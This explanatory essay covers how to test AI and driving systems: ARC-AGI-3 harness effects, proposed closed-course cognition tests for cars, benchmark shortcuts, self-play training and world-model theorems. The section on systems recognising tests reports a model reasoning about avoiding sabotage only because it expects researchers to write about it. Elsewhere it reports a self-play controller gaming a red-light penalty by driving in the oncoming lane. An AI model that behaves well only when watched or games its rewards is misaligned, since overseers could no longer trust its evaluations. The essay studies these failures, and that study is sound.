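The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning set to "none" in the Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The article also corrects a comparison TNW had published between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

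OpenAI had noticed a similar effect in July. ARC Prize's harness at the time deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its early moves too, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of moves and brief notes. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed old history instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, and the public games are the easier ones, but the explanation fits what happened with Astra.

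Some harnesses raise scores by supplying human ideas. In one early trial, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a game without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying a few public games. The harness contained a strategy that happened to suit that game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that results from such harnesses provide little evidence about general intelligence.

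Astra's Adapter seems different, because remembering one's own reasoning is useful for almost any long task and gives no hints about these games. The human players also kept their memories between moves. The 99.9% score is therefore the better guide to what Astra can do with its normal memory. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the criticism that rival developers can't use the Adapter. That is a good reason to use the 62.7% score when comparing Astra with other companies' models, but it doesn't show that Astra failed to learn the games.

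Claims about cars can also differ in what they mean by "the system". A driving controller has its own equivalent of a harness, including maps, sensor processing, the layer that checks its paths and sometimes remote staff. If removing the map halves the controller's success rate on a test, testers should credit the original pass to the controller and map together.

With the Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on this model as the beginning of AGI. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but said, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in life. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes results by harness. A later model could improve on 62.7%, but scores with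 the Adapter are already close to the maximum.

The games also change only when the player moves, so a model can take as long over each move as its budget allows. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game. A car in traffic has a tenth of a second to respond, and Astra's score doesn't show that it could learn anything at that speed.

### A battery for a car

A driving controller couldn't play these games, because it outputs only a path and may have no way to process a coloured grid. But examiners can learn a good deal from a path if they design the choices carefully. Psychologists test infants in a similar way, by watching where they look or reach. On a closed course, examiners could set up situations in which the way a car goes depends on whether it has understood something.

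**Remembering a hidden order.** An officer signals the car to stop, as in the Waymo collision of May 2026, and then a lorry blocks the car's view of her. Examiners keep her hidden for 2, 5, 10, 20 or 40 seconds, depending on the trial. A car might wait every time whether or not it remembers the order, so they add trials in which the officer gives no order, waves the car on before the lorry arrives, or cancels the order and walks away in view of the car. A car with a fixed time limit would move off after the same delay each time, while one that kept track of the order and the officer would respond to what she had done.

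The car has to wait, then go when the officer signals again. This tests what *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls prospective memory, which is remembering to do something when a cue appears. The longest delay the car can manage would also give an ability score of the kind Zhou and colleagues recommend.

One test could check whether a car can learn what a sign means from one demonstration. The car follows another vehicle past an invented sign with black and white stripes and towards a fork. The left branch has a striped post and the right branch has a plain one, and the vehicle in front goes left. When the car meets the sign again at a different fork, the striped post is on the right, so a car that has learned only to turn left will take the wrong branch.

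One demonstration can have several reasonable interpretations, so examiners should first check that people usually find the intended one. They then need to test the car on many more rules, each with a new sign. A car that guessed between two branches each time would have about a one in 50,000 chance of getting at least 19 of 20 unfamiliar rules right.

That rules out luck, but it doesn't measure the car's ability very precisely. The success rate is 95%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 75% to 99.9%. This interval follows the same logic as the one for Waymo's serious crashes.

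The car's score means little until we know how people score on the same test. They should see the same single demonstration through a windscreen and answer by driving, with nobody explaining the sign in words. If a large sample of drivers averaged 60%, the car would clearly be better than average at this task, but if they averaged 99%, it might be as good or much worse. If the car got 190 out of 200 right, the interval for its accuracy would narrow to about 91% to 97.6%, and it would be clearly worse than drivers who averaged 99%.

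The calculation also assumes that the 20 rules are a fair sample of the rules we care about. If every rule involves matching a pattern to a post, the test shows little more than that the car can learn signs of that kind. Testing 20 people would show how much people differ, but testing the same software in 20 identical cars wouldn't help.

**Inferring a false belief.** This test adapts the Sally-Anne task to driving. A woman leaves a suitcase beside the left branch of a fork. While she is turned away making a phone call, a helper moves it beside the right branch. She then turns round to fetch it, and the car must choose a branch before she sets off. She will walk left because she believes the suitcase is still there, so the car should go right to avoid having to stop for her. For safety, a padded robot can play the woman.

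In a matching second trial, she watches the helper move the suitcase. She will now walk to the right, so the car should go left. The suitcase ends up in the same place in both trials, and only her belief about where it is differs. A car that keeps away from the suitcase will pass the second trial and fail the first. A car that keeps away from where she left it will pass only the first. A car that guesses will get both right a quarter of the time, so examiners would need several pairs of trials.

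The car might fail for reasons unrelated to beliefs, such as not detecting the suitcase or not predicting that people fetch their luggage. Examiners can check for these problems by including an easier trial in which nobody moves the suitcase.

**Suppressing a habit.** After a single demonstration, the car learns that a purple lamp beside the road means "wait until the lamp goes out". Examiners first test this on an empty stretch. The car then passes 30 ordinary green lights before it meets one with a lit purple lamp beside it. If it waits on the empty stretch but drives through this green light, it learned the rule but couldn't suppress its usual response. Examiners then present more ordinary green lights, because a car that now stops at all of them hasn't shown that it can control the habit either.

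If the purple lamp meant "drive through the red light", the layer that enforces traffic law might block the path even if the controller had learned the rule. A rule that tells the car to wait avoids this problem, because no such layer would stop a car from waiting.

In all four tests, examiners could also let the car ask for help, record the request and then refuse it. If the car asked mostly before trials that it then failed, it would have some knowledge of its own limits. Israelsen and colleagues argue that autonomous systems generally lack this knowledge, and propose that machines calculate their confidence from factors such as past experience and the quality of their model of the world. They tested parts of the method on a simulated delivery robot.

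A car with a frozen network might fail the sign and lamp tests however well it drives, unless it can store a new rule without retraining. That failure would be informative, because such a car also couldn't learn from an unfamiliar sign on a real road. A pass would show some flexibility within driving. To see whether that flexibility has practical value, examiners could check whether cars with higher scores later had fewer incidents involving officers, roadworks and pedestrians. The scores would mean much less once developers had trained their cars on the tests, so examiners would have to keep inventing new rules.

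### When the examiner knows less

An examiner may mark a correct answer wrong because they missed something. In the suitcase test, a very perceptive car might notice that the woman saw the helper reflected in a shop window. It would correctly expect her to walk to the right, but the examiner would record a failure to understand false beliefs.

This problem gets worse as systems improve. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to rate the demands of their questions and confirmed that its ratings agreed with people's. For a task that no person understood, they would have no reliable human ratings to check the model's against. Their scales have no upper limit in theory, but their rating method groups everything from level 5 upwards together, so it would not help distinguish an outstanding system from a far better one.

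ARC-AGI-3 has a similar limit by design. If people need 20 actions to win a game, a system that wins in 2 scores hardly higher than one that wins in 17. ARC Prize limits the credit so that a single trick won't distort the total, but as a result the score doesn't show whether a system found a trick or understood the game much more deeply.

ARC Prize had predicted that AI systems would need more actions than people even when they solved a game, but Astra then used about half as many as people per level. Astra wrote its visible notes in a compact notation it had made up. ARC Prize could read and explain parts of these notes, but it couldn't see the reasoning that the Adapter preserved.

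Examiners don't have to be as able as the system if they can judge the outcome. A weak chess player can see who won, and an examiner can measure whether the car reached the end of the course quickly without forcing anyone to stop. In the reflection example, the woman's actual movement would show that the car was right. Outcomes are less useful for explaining success, since luck and ability can produce the same result. Repeating the trial with the window covered would help explain it, but only if an examiner suspected that the window mattered.

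### When the system recognises the test

In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and reduce their pollution while it lasted. The software needed no intelligence to do this, because the test conditions were easy to identify. A closed driving course is also easy to identify, because it has clean tarmac, few shops and foam dummies for pedestrians.

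A driving system could behave differently on a test track than on the road without anyone intending it. If its training included many recordings from test tracks, it might have learned to be especially careful near foam dummies. The examiners would then overestimate how careful it is near people.

More capable models may also reason about being tested. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's 2026 safety report, thezvi writes that the model is much more aware of being evaluated, but that mixed evidence leaves the effect on its behaviour unclear. The commentary quotes the model deciding against sabotaging software because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. Behaving well for that reason is poor evidence of how the model would behave if it did not expect researchers to write about it.

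Gemini 3's knowledge of the ARC colour code shows that it had learned the test's format, which can raise its score. This is weaker evidence of test recognition, because it doesn't show that the model detected that it was being evaluated or changed its behaviour as a result. Both examples come from general-purpose models, so they don't establish that any driving controller recognises tests. The risk would grow if developers gave such models more control over the car.

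Examiners could check whether a car drives differently on a test course by comparing its ordinary behaviour there and on public roads. If it leaves cyclists 1.5 metres of room on the course but 1 metre on similar streets, its course results should count for less. Examiners could also place harmless surprises on public roads, such as an unfamiliar but legal sign, without telling the developer when. They couldn't stage a false police officer or a child running out there, so they would still need a closed course for the most dangerous situations.

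Human drivers behave differently in tests too. Learners check their mirrors conspicuously for the examiner, and many stop once they have a licence. Drivers who provide the baseline on a closed course will also be more careful than usual, so comparing the car with them won't show how either drives when nobody is watching.

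## What can simulators, driving benchmarks and new cities show?

Examiners can stage only a limited number of situations on a closed course, and some are too dangerous to stage. Simulators remove both limits. Their value as evidence depends largely on whether the simulated world responds to what the car does.

### One lane change, tested two ways

In an open-loop test, examiners give the driving software camera images from a recorded human drive, ask it for a path for the next few seconds and compare that path with the one the human took. The recording then continues unchanged, whatever path the software chose. Suppose a human was driving on a freeway at 100 km/h when a van cut in from the right, and she braked gently. If the software would have moved left, the next images still show the view from a car that stayed in its lane and braked. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay,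 where the traffic moves but does not react to you.

In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car where the software steers it and redraws the scene from there. If the car moves into the left lane, a driver there may have to brake, and the software must handle the result.

Closed-loop tests also expose errors that accumulate. Suppose the software drifts 20 centimetres to the left every second. In the open-loop test, each new prediction starts from the human driver's position in the middle of the lane, so the error after one second is never more than 20 centimetres. In the closed-loop test, a car 2 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide would cross the line within four seconds.

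Open-loop tests have the advantage of using real images and real traffic. In a simulator, both are generated, and the simulated drivers may not behave like people.

### Good scores without cameras

For several years, many researchers compared end-to-end planners with open-loop tests on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded scenes of about 20 seconds each. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues tested a small network called Ego-MLP that received only the car's speed, acceleration and heading, and a command such as "turn left", with no images.

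Ego-MLP's predicted positions over the next three seconds were on average 0.35 metres from where the human driver went. Two leading planners that also used cameras, UniAD and VAD, were off by 0.46 and 0.37 metres. Ego-MLP's error was low mainly because the cars were going straight in 73.9% of the data, so a planner can usually do well by continuing the car's current motion.

The camera-based planners had apparently learned the same shortcut. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its planned paths hardly got worse. Its paths became highly impractical, however, when they changed its speed input to 100 metres a second.

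The planners differed more clearly in how often their paths crossed the edge of the road, which was 2.9% of cases for Ego-MLP and 1.6% for UniAD. The old scores measured how well a planner imitated ordinary driving and gave little evidence that it understood the road.

### What newer benchmarks reward

NAVSIM, released in 2024, still uses recorded scenes but scores the consequences of a plan. The software proposes a path for four seconds, a simulated car follows it, and the other vehicles move as they did in the recording. *S2Planner* (2026) gives the formula for each scene:

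PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable surface. The rest of the score is multiplied by both, so a plan that leaves the road scores zero. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap from a collision, and C measures comfort. A car that never moved could still score (0 + 5 + 2)/12, or 58%.

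In January 2026, *Driving on Registers* (2026) reported a score of 94.6 for a planner called DrivoR. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) gives the human drivers' score as 94.8. The totals are almost equal, but the parts are not:

| | Human drivers | DrivoR |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 100 | 99.1 |
| Stays on drivable surface | 100 | 99.2 |
| Safe time gap | 100 | 96.9 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 100 |
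| Progress | 87.5 | 91.6 |
| **Total** | **94.8** | **94.6** |

DrivoR made up for its unsafe plans by driving further. A collision score of 99.1 means roughly one crash per hundred scenes, or one for every seven minutes of tested driving. The comparison is a little unfair to DrivoR, which could not revise its plan during the four seconds. The human drivers also had an advantage on collisions because the recorded traffic had reacted to them, not to DrivoR.

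NAVSIM's second version adds checks such as whether the car obeys traffic lights and drives in the right direction. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) lists scores of 83.6 to 89.9 for eight rival planners that use only cameras, and 97.9 for human drivers. A harder set of scenes also tests recovery. According to *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), this test multiplies the score for each real scene by the average score on simulated follow-ups that start from slightly different positions. Even this test doesn't show how the software would handle the consequences of a long series of its own decisions.

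Bench2Drive is a fully closed-loop benchmark with 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. The routes average 150 metres, and each contains one dangerous situation. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for violations. The success rate is the share of routes finished on time with no violations. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a driving score of 77.9 and a success rate of 55%, the best among the systems it compares, though not necessarily the record.

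Closed-loop tests can have shortcuts too. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) built a dummy planner that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 5 metres a second and steers towards the next point on the route. On ten Bench2Drive routes it scored 48.6, close to VAD's 52.4 and UniAD's 53.4.

They also found that the benchmark's own control software often replaced a planner's steering angle with one that pointed towards the route. Without this help, UniAD's score fell to 19.8 and it completed no route successfully, while VAD's score hardly changed. The benchmark's comfort score rose almost exactly in line with the time a car spent standing still, so it ranked the cars that got stuck most often as the most comfortable.

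Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe a Waymo benchmark of 4,021 clips of rare events, such as a flock of birds or a falling scooter. Such events make up less than 0.03% of driving. To show how rare they are, the team searched 6.4 million miles of recordings. Software picked out 6,888 miles as unusual, and reviewers kept about 30% of the flagged miles.

Experts then rate three possible paths for each event on a scale from 0 to 10. A planner gets the rating of the path it matches best. At normal city speeds, its planned position three seconds ahead can be a metre to the side of that path without losing points. At 1.2 metres, a rating of 10 falls to about 6.3. The minimum score is 4, even for a planner that goes straight on when every rated path turns right. The best entry reported in 2025 scored 7.986, about two-thirds of the way from 4 to 10.

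This approach accepts several good answers, unlike older open-loop tests. However, it is still open-loop, and a sensible path that no expert rated may also get a 4.

DrivoR's results show how much the choice of test matters. It scored 94.6 on NAVSIM. In closed-loop driving on the extreme scenarios of another benchmark, HUGSIM, it scored 32.5 and completed 47.1% of the route on average, according to *SimVTA* (2026). The two benchmarks use different scales, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure how much worse it drove. But anyone who had seen only the NAVSIM score would probably have expected it to complete more than half the route.

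*Fail2Drive* (2026) measures generalisation separately from general driving skill by using pairs of CARLA routes. The two routes in each pair present the same traffic situation at the same place, but one adds something unfamiliar in appearance, layout or behaviour. If a planner succeeds on 80% of the ordinary routes and 50% of the altered ones, the change explains the 30-point gap, not the difficulty of the junction.

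### Gigaflow: practice without human drivers

A controller can also learn to drive in simulation without any examples from people. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained one with a simulator called Gigaflow. The method, self-play, puts many copies of the same controller on the road together. Each copy gains reward for reaching its destination and keeping to its lane, and loses reward for collisions, running red lights and harsh movements.

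The researchers varied the vehicles, from bicycles to lorries, and the rewards, so that some copies were cautious and a few would drive against the traffic. Over a full training run, the copies drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

Without further training, the controller beat the previous best results on three benchmarks with different maps, traffic and scoring rules. On one of them, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers examined each one and judged that the controller could have avoided only five. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into the controller's car or the collision was already under way when the scenario began.

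In a separate long simulation, the controller averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The two figures don't show that the controller is safer, because every other road user in the simulation ran the same controller, with its settings adjusted to put safety first, while American drivers share the road with drunk drivers.

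The simulator also left out much of what makes driving hard. The controller received the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users as numbers, so it never had to find them in an image. It treated every stationary obstacle as a parked vehicle. The simulator had no equivalent of a police officer's hand signal or a handwritten sign. The researchers acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation and largely bypassed perception.

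Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, applied the approach to a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run a real car. On a set of CARLA routes, their two controllers scored 30 and 29, while Gigaflow's scored 93. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had far less practice, so this wasn't an exact replication.

These controllers' failures show what they learn from rewards and penalties. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for crossing it. One controller sometimes avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. A person who knows what a red light is for would not expect that to be an acceptable way through. The controller also usually drove past stop signs unless another vehicle was coming, because it received no reward for stopping.

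Gigaflow's controller is broad within driving, since it coped with unfamiliar maps and with drivers who behaved differently from its own copies. But its network can output only driving actions, and nobody has shown that it learns anything after training ends. It also needed about 90 million kilometres of training before all the cars in one test could reliably merge from several blocked lanes into one. That counts heavily against it on Chollet's measure of learning efficiency.

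### From Boston to Singapore

A new city is a more direct test of generality within driving, because the task stays the same while the streets, signs and habits change. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to imitate drivers in Boston and then tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its destination in 42% of the nine-second scenarios. Most failures involved leaving the road or running out of time, and only 3.9% of all scenarios involved a collision with another vehicle.

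A controller trained in Singapore did badly in Boston too. In one scenario, its car kept to the left, as it would have in Singapore, and hit another car head-on. People also make this mistake abroad, but most can change sides after being told once.

The researchers then had the Boston controller practise against copies of itself on a map of Singapore, using local speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of Singapore drivers. The controller's success rate rose to between 87% and 94%. Extra practice in Boston helped much less, so most of the gain was specific to the city where the controller practised.

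This makes the method general rather than the controller. The same procedure worked for Boston and Pittsburgh, but for each city people had to supply a map and train for another billion steps. Wang and colleagues also note that a map doesn't capture local driving customs and that their simulation leaves out perception.

Gigaflow's controller trained partly on mirror images of its maps, which probably made left-hand traffic easier for it. One of its benchmarks included places where people drive on the left, such as Singapore. The controller would already have driven on the left in training before it was tested on Singapore's streets, which were new to it.

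The same caution applies to new vehicles. Gigaflow's controller can squeeze a narrow vehicle past an obstacle and make a three-point turn with a long one, but it was trained on vehicles of many sizes. Sisask and colleagues found that their controllers made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the researchers varied how strongly the training vehicles responded to steering and acceleration. Human drivers also have to adjust to the steering of an unfamiliar car, but they usually do so within a few streets.

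### What companies report about expansion

Developers have published much less about how their cars perform in new places than about where they operate. Wang and colleagues cite Wayve's account of driving in 500 cities. According to their summary, a large model can drive in a new city without local training if the city is similar enough to those it learned from, but it still needs recordings of local drivers where traffic is very different.

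Waymo prepares each city in advance. It says detailed maps give its safety checks a head start, so that it can carry passengers without a driver from the first trip. In 2025 it announced that it would begin in Tokyo by collecting data with people at the wheel. This is a sensible way to launch a taxi service, but it makes it hard to tell how well the cars would have driven without the preparation.

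Language models may reduce some of this work. Wang and colleagues describe LLaDA, a system that reads a local traffic code and corrects driving plans that break it. They say it works for written rules but struggles with skills that depend on the shape of the road, which no traffic code explains.

### A fair test of transfer

Suppose a safety driver intervenes 20 times while a car covers 200,000 kilometres in its home city, or once per 10,000 kilometres. In a city that is new to the car and its makers and absent from its training data, she intervenes 12 times in the first 10,000 kilometres. The transfer ratio, which is the intervention rate in the new city divided by the rate at home, is 12, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 25.

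If the ratio then halves with every further 20,000 kilometres, it will fall to 1.5 after another 60,000. Examiners could call this the point at which the gap has closed, but they should also record what it took to close it. Here are three invented cars with the same home record:

| Car | Help from its makers | Ratio in first 10,000 km | Distance until ratio is 1.5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared | New map, 500,000 km of local recordings | 1.3 | None |
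| Frozen | None, and no updates | 3 | Never |
| Self-updating | None, but it learns from its own trips | 12 | 70,000 km |

The prepared car is the best choice for passengers, but its result provides the least evidence of generality. The frozen car arrived with the most transferable skill. The self-updating car arrived with less, but it was the only one that learned the city on its own.

The ratio can mislead by itself. A car that needs help every 10 kilometres in both cities has a perfect ratio of 1, so examiners must report the rates too. A safety driver may also intervene sooner on streets she doesn't know. To correct for this, examiners could replay each intervention in a closed-loop simulator and count only those in which the car, without help, would have crashed, broken the law or got stuck.

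Good cars are harder to test because they rarely need intervention. To show with 95% confidence that the intervention rate in an unseen city is less than 1.5 times the rate in a familiar one, examiners would need about 47 interventions in each city, even if the car drove equally well in both. At one intervention per 10,000 kilometres, the car would have to drive 470,000 kilometres in each. Over that distance, the new city would become familiar to the car unless the examiners froze the software or used a series of new cities.

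### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A developer has no crash records from driverless service when it first decides whether to remove the safety driver. It can base the decision on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The case breaks a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

Suppose one of the smaller claims is that a car will avoid a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van on any 30 mph street in its area. Engineers can simulate 100,000 versions of this event with different distances, speeds and lighting. They then stage 50 of them with a dummy on a closed course. If the real car needs two more metres to stop than the simulated one, they have to correct the simulator and run all 100,000 again. Finally, they compare the simulated pedestrians with those the cars have met on public roads. If real people often step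 out pushing a pram and no simulated person did, the evidence for the claim leaves out a common situation.

Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the others, since simulation lacks realism, closed courses lack variety and road miles contain few emergencies. Waymo uses all three, along with expert judgement, and says it releases new software only after confirming the "absence of unreasonable risk". It also argues that nothing can replace driving without a human in the car. This argument favours Waymo, which has the most such miles, but it is still a good one because a safety driver may correct a problem before anyone notices it.

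Another possible weakness in Waymo's process is that its driving software, its simulator and the automated "critic" that judges the car's driving all derive from the same underlying model. Waymo warns that without a good critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". If the model can't recognise a certain kind of roadworks, the car may drive into them, the simulator may never produce them and the critic may fail to flag the mistake. Closed courses and reports from outsiders are valuable partly because they don't depend on the model.

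A safety case also depends on assumptions about where the car will drive. If the area has no snow, the engineers need no evidence about ice. When the service moves to a colder city, the evidence about how the software stops for red lights may still apply, but the stopping distances don't. The engineers have to check each claim again, even if the car has never had an accident. They also have to do this for different kinds of road within one city. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways but not from ordinary streets.

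A developer can strengthen a safety case by limiting what the car does, without making the car more capable. For example, the developer can keep a car that can't interpret hand signals away from places where police direct traffic.

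## Does it matter how the controller reaches its decisions?

Two cars could drive identically in every situation even if one works out what to do and the other looks it up. Philosophers disagree about whether the second car would be less intelligent.

### A machine that looks everything up

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In the 1981 philosophy paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin that way, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark. He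 compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Block extends the argument to robots. Sensors register limited detail, so a robot could receive only finitely many sequences of readings in any fixed time. A driving controller of this kind would store a steering and braking command for each sequence. If a child ran into the road after a ball, the controller would find the matching entry and brake, without estimating where she was or predicting where she would go.

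Nobody could build such a table. Block considers an estimate of 10^1500 possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The driving table would be bigger still. Even a crude camera that records 100 by 100 black or white dots can produce 2^10,000 different images, or about 10^3010, before we count colour, movement or other sensors.

Block replies that his machine only has to be imaginable, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one imaginable exception refutes a definition. Others reject the argument itself. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), argues that a machine that only memorises could not pass the Turing test. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, replies to Block that the way the machine uses language,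 not its inner workings, shows that it isn't intelligent.

For judging real cars, the size of the table matters more than Block allows. A complete table can't exist, so a car's success across an enormous variety of scenes shows that it uses rules that apply to many of them. But a car could pass a test of 200 scenes known in advance with a table of 200 entries. Block also suggests that a small set of stored replies and some tricks might do as well in conversation as most people. A controller could similarly pass many road tests with memorised responses to common scenes and a rule to brake for anything in its path.

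### Must a good controller contain a model?

Some theorists have tried to prove that anything that controls a system well enough must contain a model of it. If they were right, we could infer something about a car's inner workings from good driving alone.

The best-known argument for this is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They consider a system whose states, such as gusts of wind from the left or right, occur with fixed frequencies. A regulator responds to each state with an action, possibly choosing at random among several, and the state and action together determine the outcome. They call the regulation successful if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and rises as outcomes become more varied.

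The proof first shows that an ideal regulator can vary its action in a given state only if the actions lead to the same outcome. If it sometimes steered left and sometimes right in the same gust, with different outcomes, it could make outcomes more predictable by favouring the action whose outcome is already more common, so it wouldn't be ideal. The simplest ideal regulator always takes the same action in a given state. Conant and Ashby call this matching of actions to states a model.

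That is a very weak sense of "model". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the regulator could take the same action in every state. For example, if the outcome is the car's position, a car with its brakes permanently locked is an ideal regulator because its position never varies, so it counts as a model of the traffic around it. The example also shows that minimising entropy makes outcomes predictable, but not necessarily good. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that more complicated regulators can do equally well without being models.

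*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) objects that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in the real world. They don't hold for a driving controller, because it sees only part of the traffic, its choices are not the best possible, and its passengers care about arriving safely rather than about low entropy.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, using a different definition of a model. For example, if a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C, an observer can list the conditions the room might be in for each of the thermostat's internal states. The observer can then treat each list as the thermostat's "belief", which each new reading updates. But these beliefs can be trivial, and another observer might attribute different ones.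 If even a thermostat has a model in this sense, we learn little about a car's intelligence by finding one in it.

### What many-step goals require

Richens and colleagues require more of the agent and prove a stronger result. Their agent receives goals made up of sub-goals, such as reaching a depot, charging and then returning to the station. For every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the permitted shortfall. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. The environment must have a finite number of states, probabilities that don't change, and some route from every state to every other. Under these conditions, they prove that the agent's choices reveal a world model, meaning approximate probabilities of each action's outcomes.

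The proof uses a series of bets offered to the agent. Suppose a car braking on a certain wet slope has a 70% chance of stopping before a line, and examiners want to infer this probability from the car's choices. They give it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can signal left and then stop in time on at most six of ten attempts, or signal right and then stop in time on more than six. The second result is more likely, at 65%, so an ideal agent signals right. If the examiners change six to seven, "at most seven" becomes the more likely result, at 62%, and the agent signals left.

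The examiners can tell from the point at which the agent switches, without looking inside it, that the chance of stopping is between about 65% and 74%. With 100 attempts instead of ten, they could narrow the range to about one percentage point.

If the agent isn't ideal, the examiners' estimate of a true probability P can be wrong by at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent that handles goals with up to 101 sub-goals and falls short of ideal performance by at most 10%, the estimate of the 70% chance would be wrong by at most seven percentage points. This maximum error shrinks as the agent handles longer goals or gets closer to ideal performance.

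The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the same formula allows an error of about 0.0047, nearly five times P. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the requirement, so the theorem guarantees very little about unusual situations on the road.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results, such as an automatic emergency brake, which only needs to select the best action now. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing any of the probabilities.

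They also tested the method in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully see. This version also requires the agent to succeed at far fewer goals.

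The extension removes one obstacle to applying the theorem to cars, because no car sees everything around it. But other obstacles remain, since a wrecked car can't return to its earlier state, traffic patterns change, and a taxi accepts destinations, not arbitrary sequences of sub-goals. Nobody has shown how close any car comes to the best possible performance. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that existing cars contain world models, although engineers have built predictive models into many of them, including Waymo's.

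The theorem doesn't resolve Block's objection either, because it applies to an agent's choices regardless of what produces them. Examiners could extract the same probabilities from a giant lookup table that made the same choices. Richens and colleagues accept that their result doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan.

### Braking because the brake light is on

Engineers often train a driving network to copy recordings of human drivers. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) found that giving the network more information can make it drive worse, because it may mistake something that merely accompanies an action for the cause of that action.

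The standard example is a dashboard lamp that lights up when the driver brakes. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a network that is trained on images showing the lamp and learns to brake only when the lamp is on. The lamp is an effect of braking, but it predicts braking well because people usually brake for a few seconds at a time. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) attributes the connection to a common cause, a hazard in the road that makes the driver brake and so turns on the lamp.

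Suppose a recording contains 1,000 images taken a tenth of a second apart, and the driver brakes ten times for two seconds each. The lamp in each image shows whether she was braking a moment earlier. A network that copies the lamp will be wrong only at the start and end of each braking period, or in 20 images, so its decisions will match hers 98% of the time. But it misses all ten moments when she begins to brake. If it drives the car itself, it will never brake, because it brakes only when the lamp is on, and the lamp comes on only after braking has begun.

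*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) deals with a related fault called the inertia problem. In recordings, a stationary car usually stays still for the next moment, so a network may learn to remain stopped after the road has cleared. The planners that ignored blank camera images but reacted to a false speed used a similar shortcut.

To find out whether the network responds to a child or to the lamp, examiners can change one and leave the other as it is:

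| Scene | Network that responds to the child | Network that responds to the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Child in road, lamp on | Brakes | Brakes |
| Empty road, lamp off | Keeps going | Keeps going |
| Child in road, lamp off | Brakes | Keeps going |
| Empty road, lamp on | Keeps going | Brakes |

Ordinary recordings consist almost entirely of the first two scenes, in which the networks behave alike. The last two scenes require an intervention, such as editing the image to switch off the lamp.

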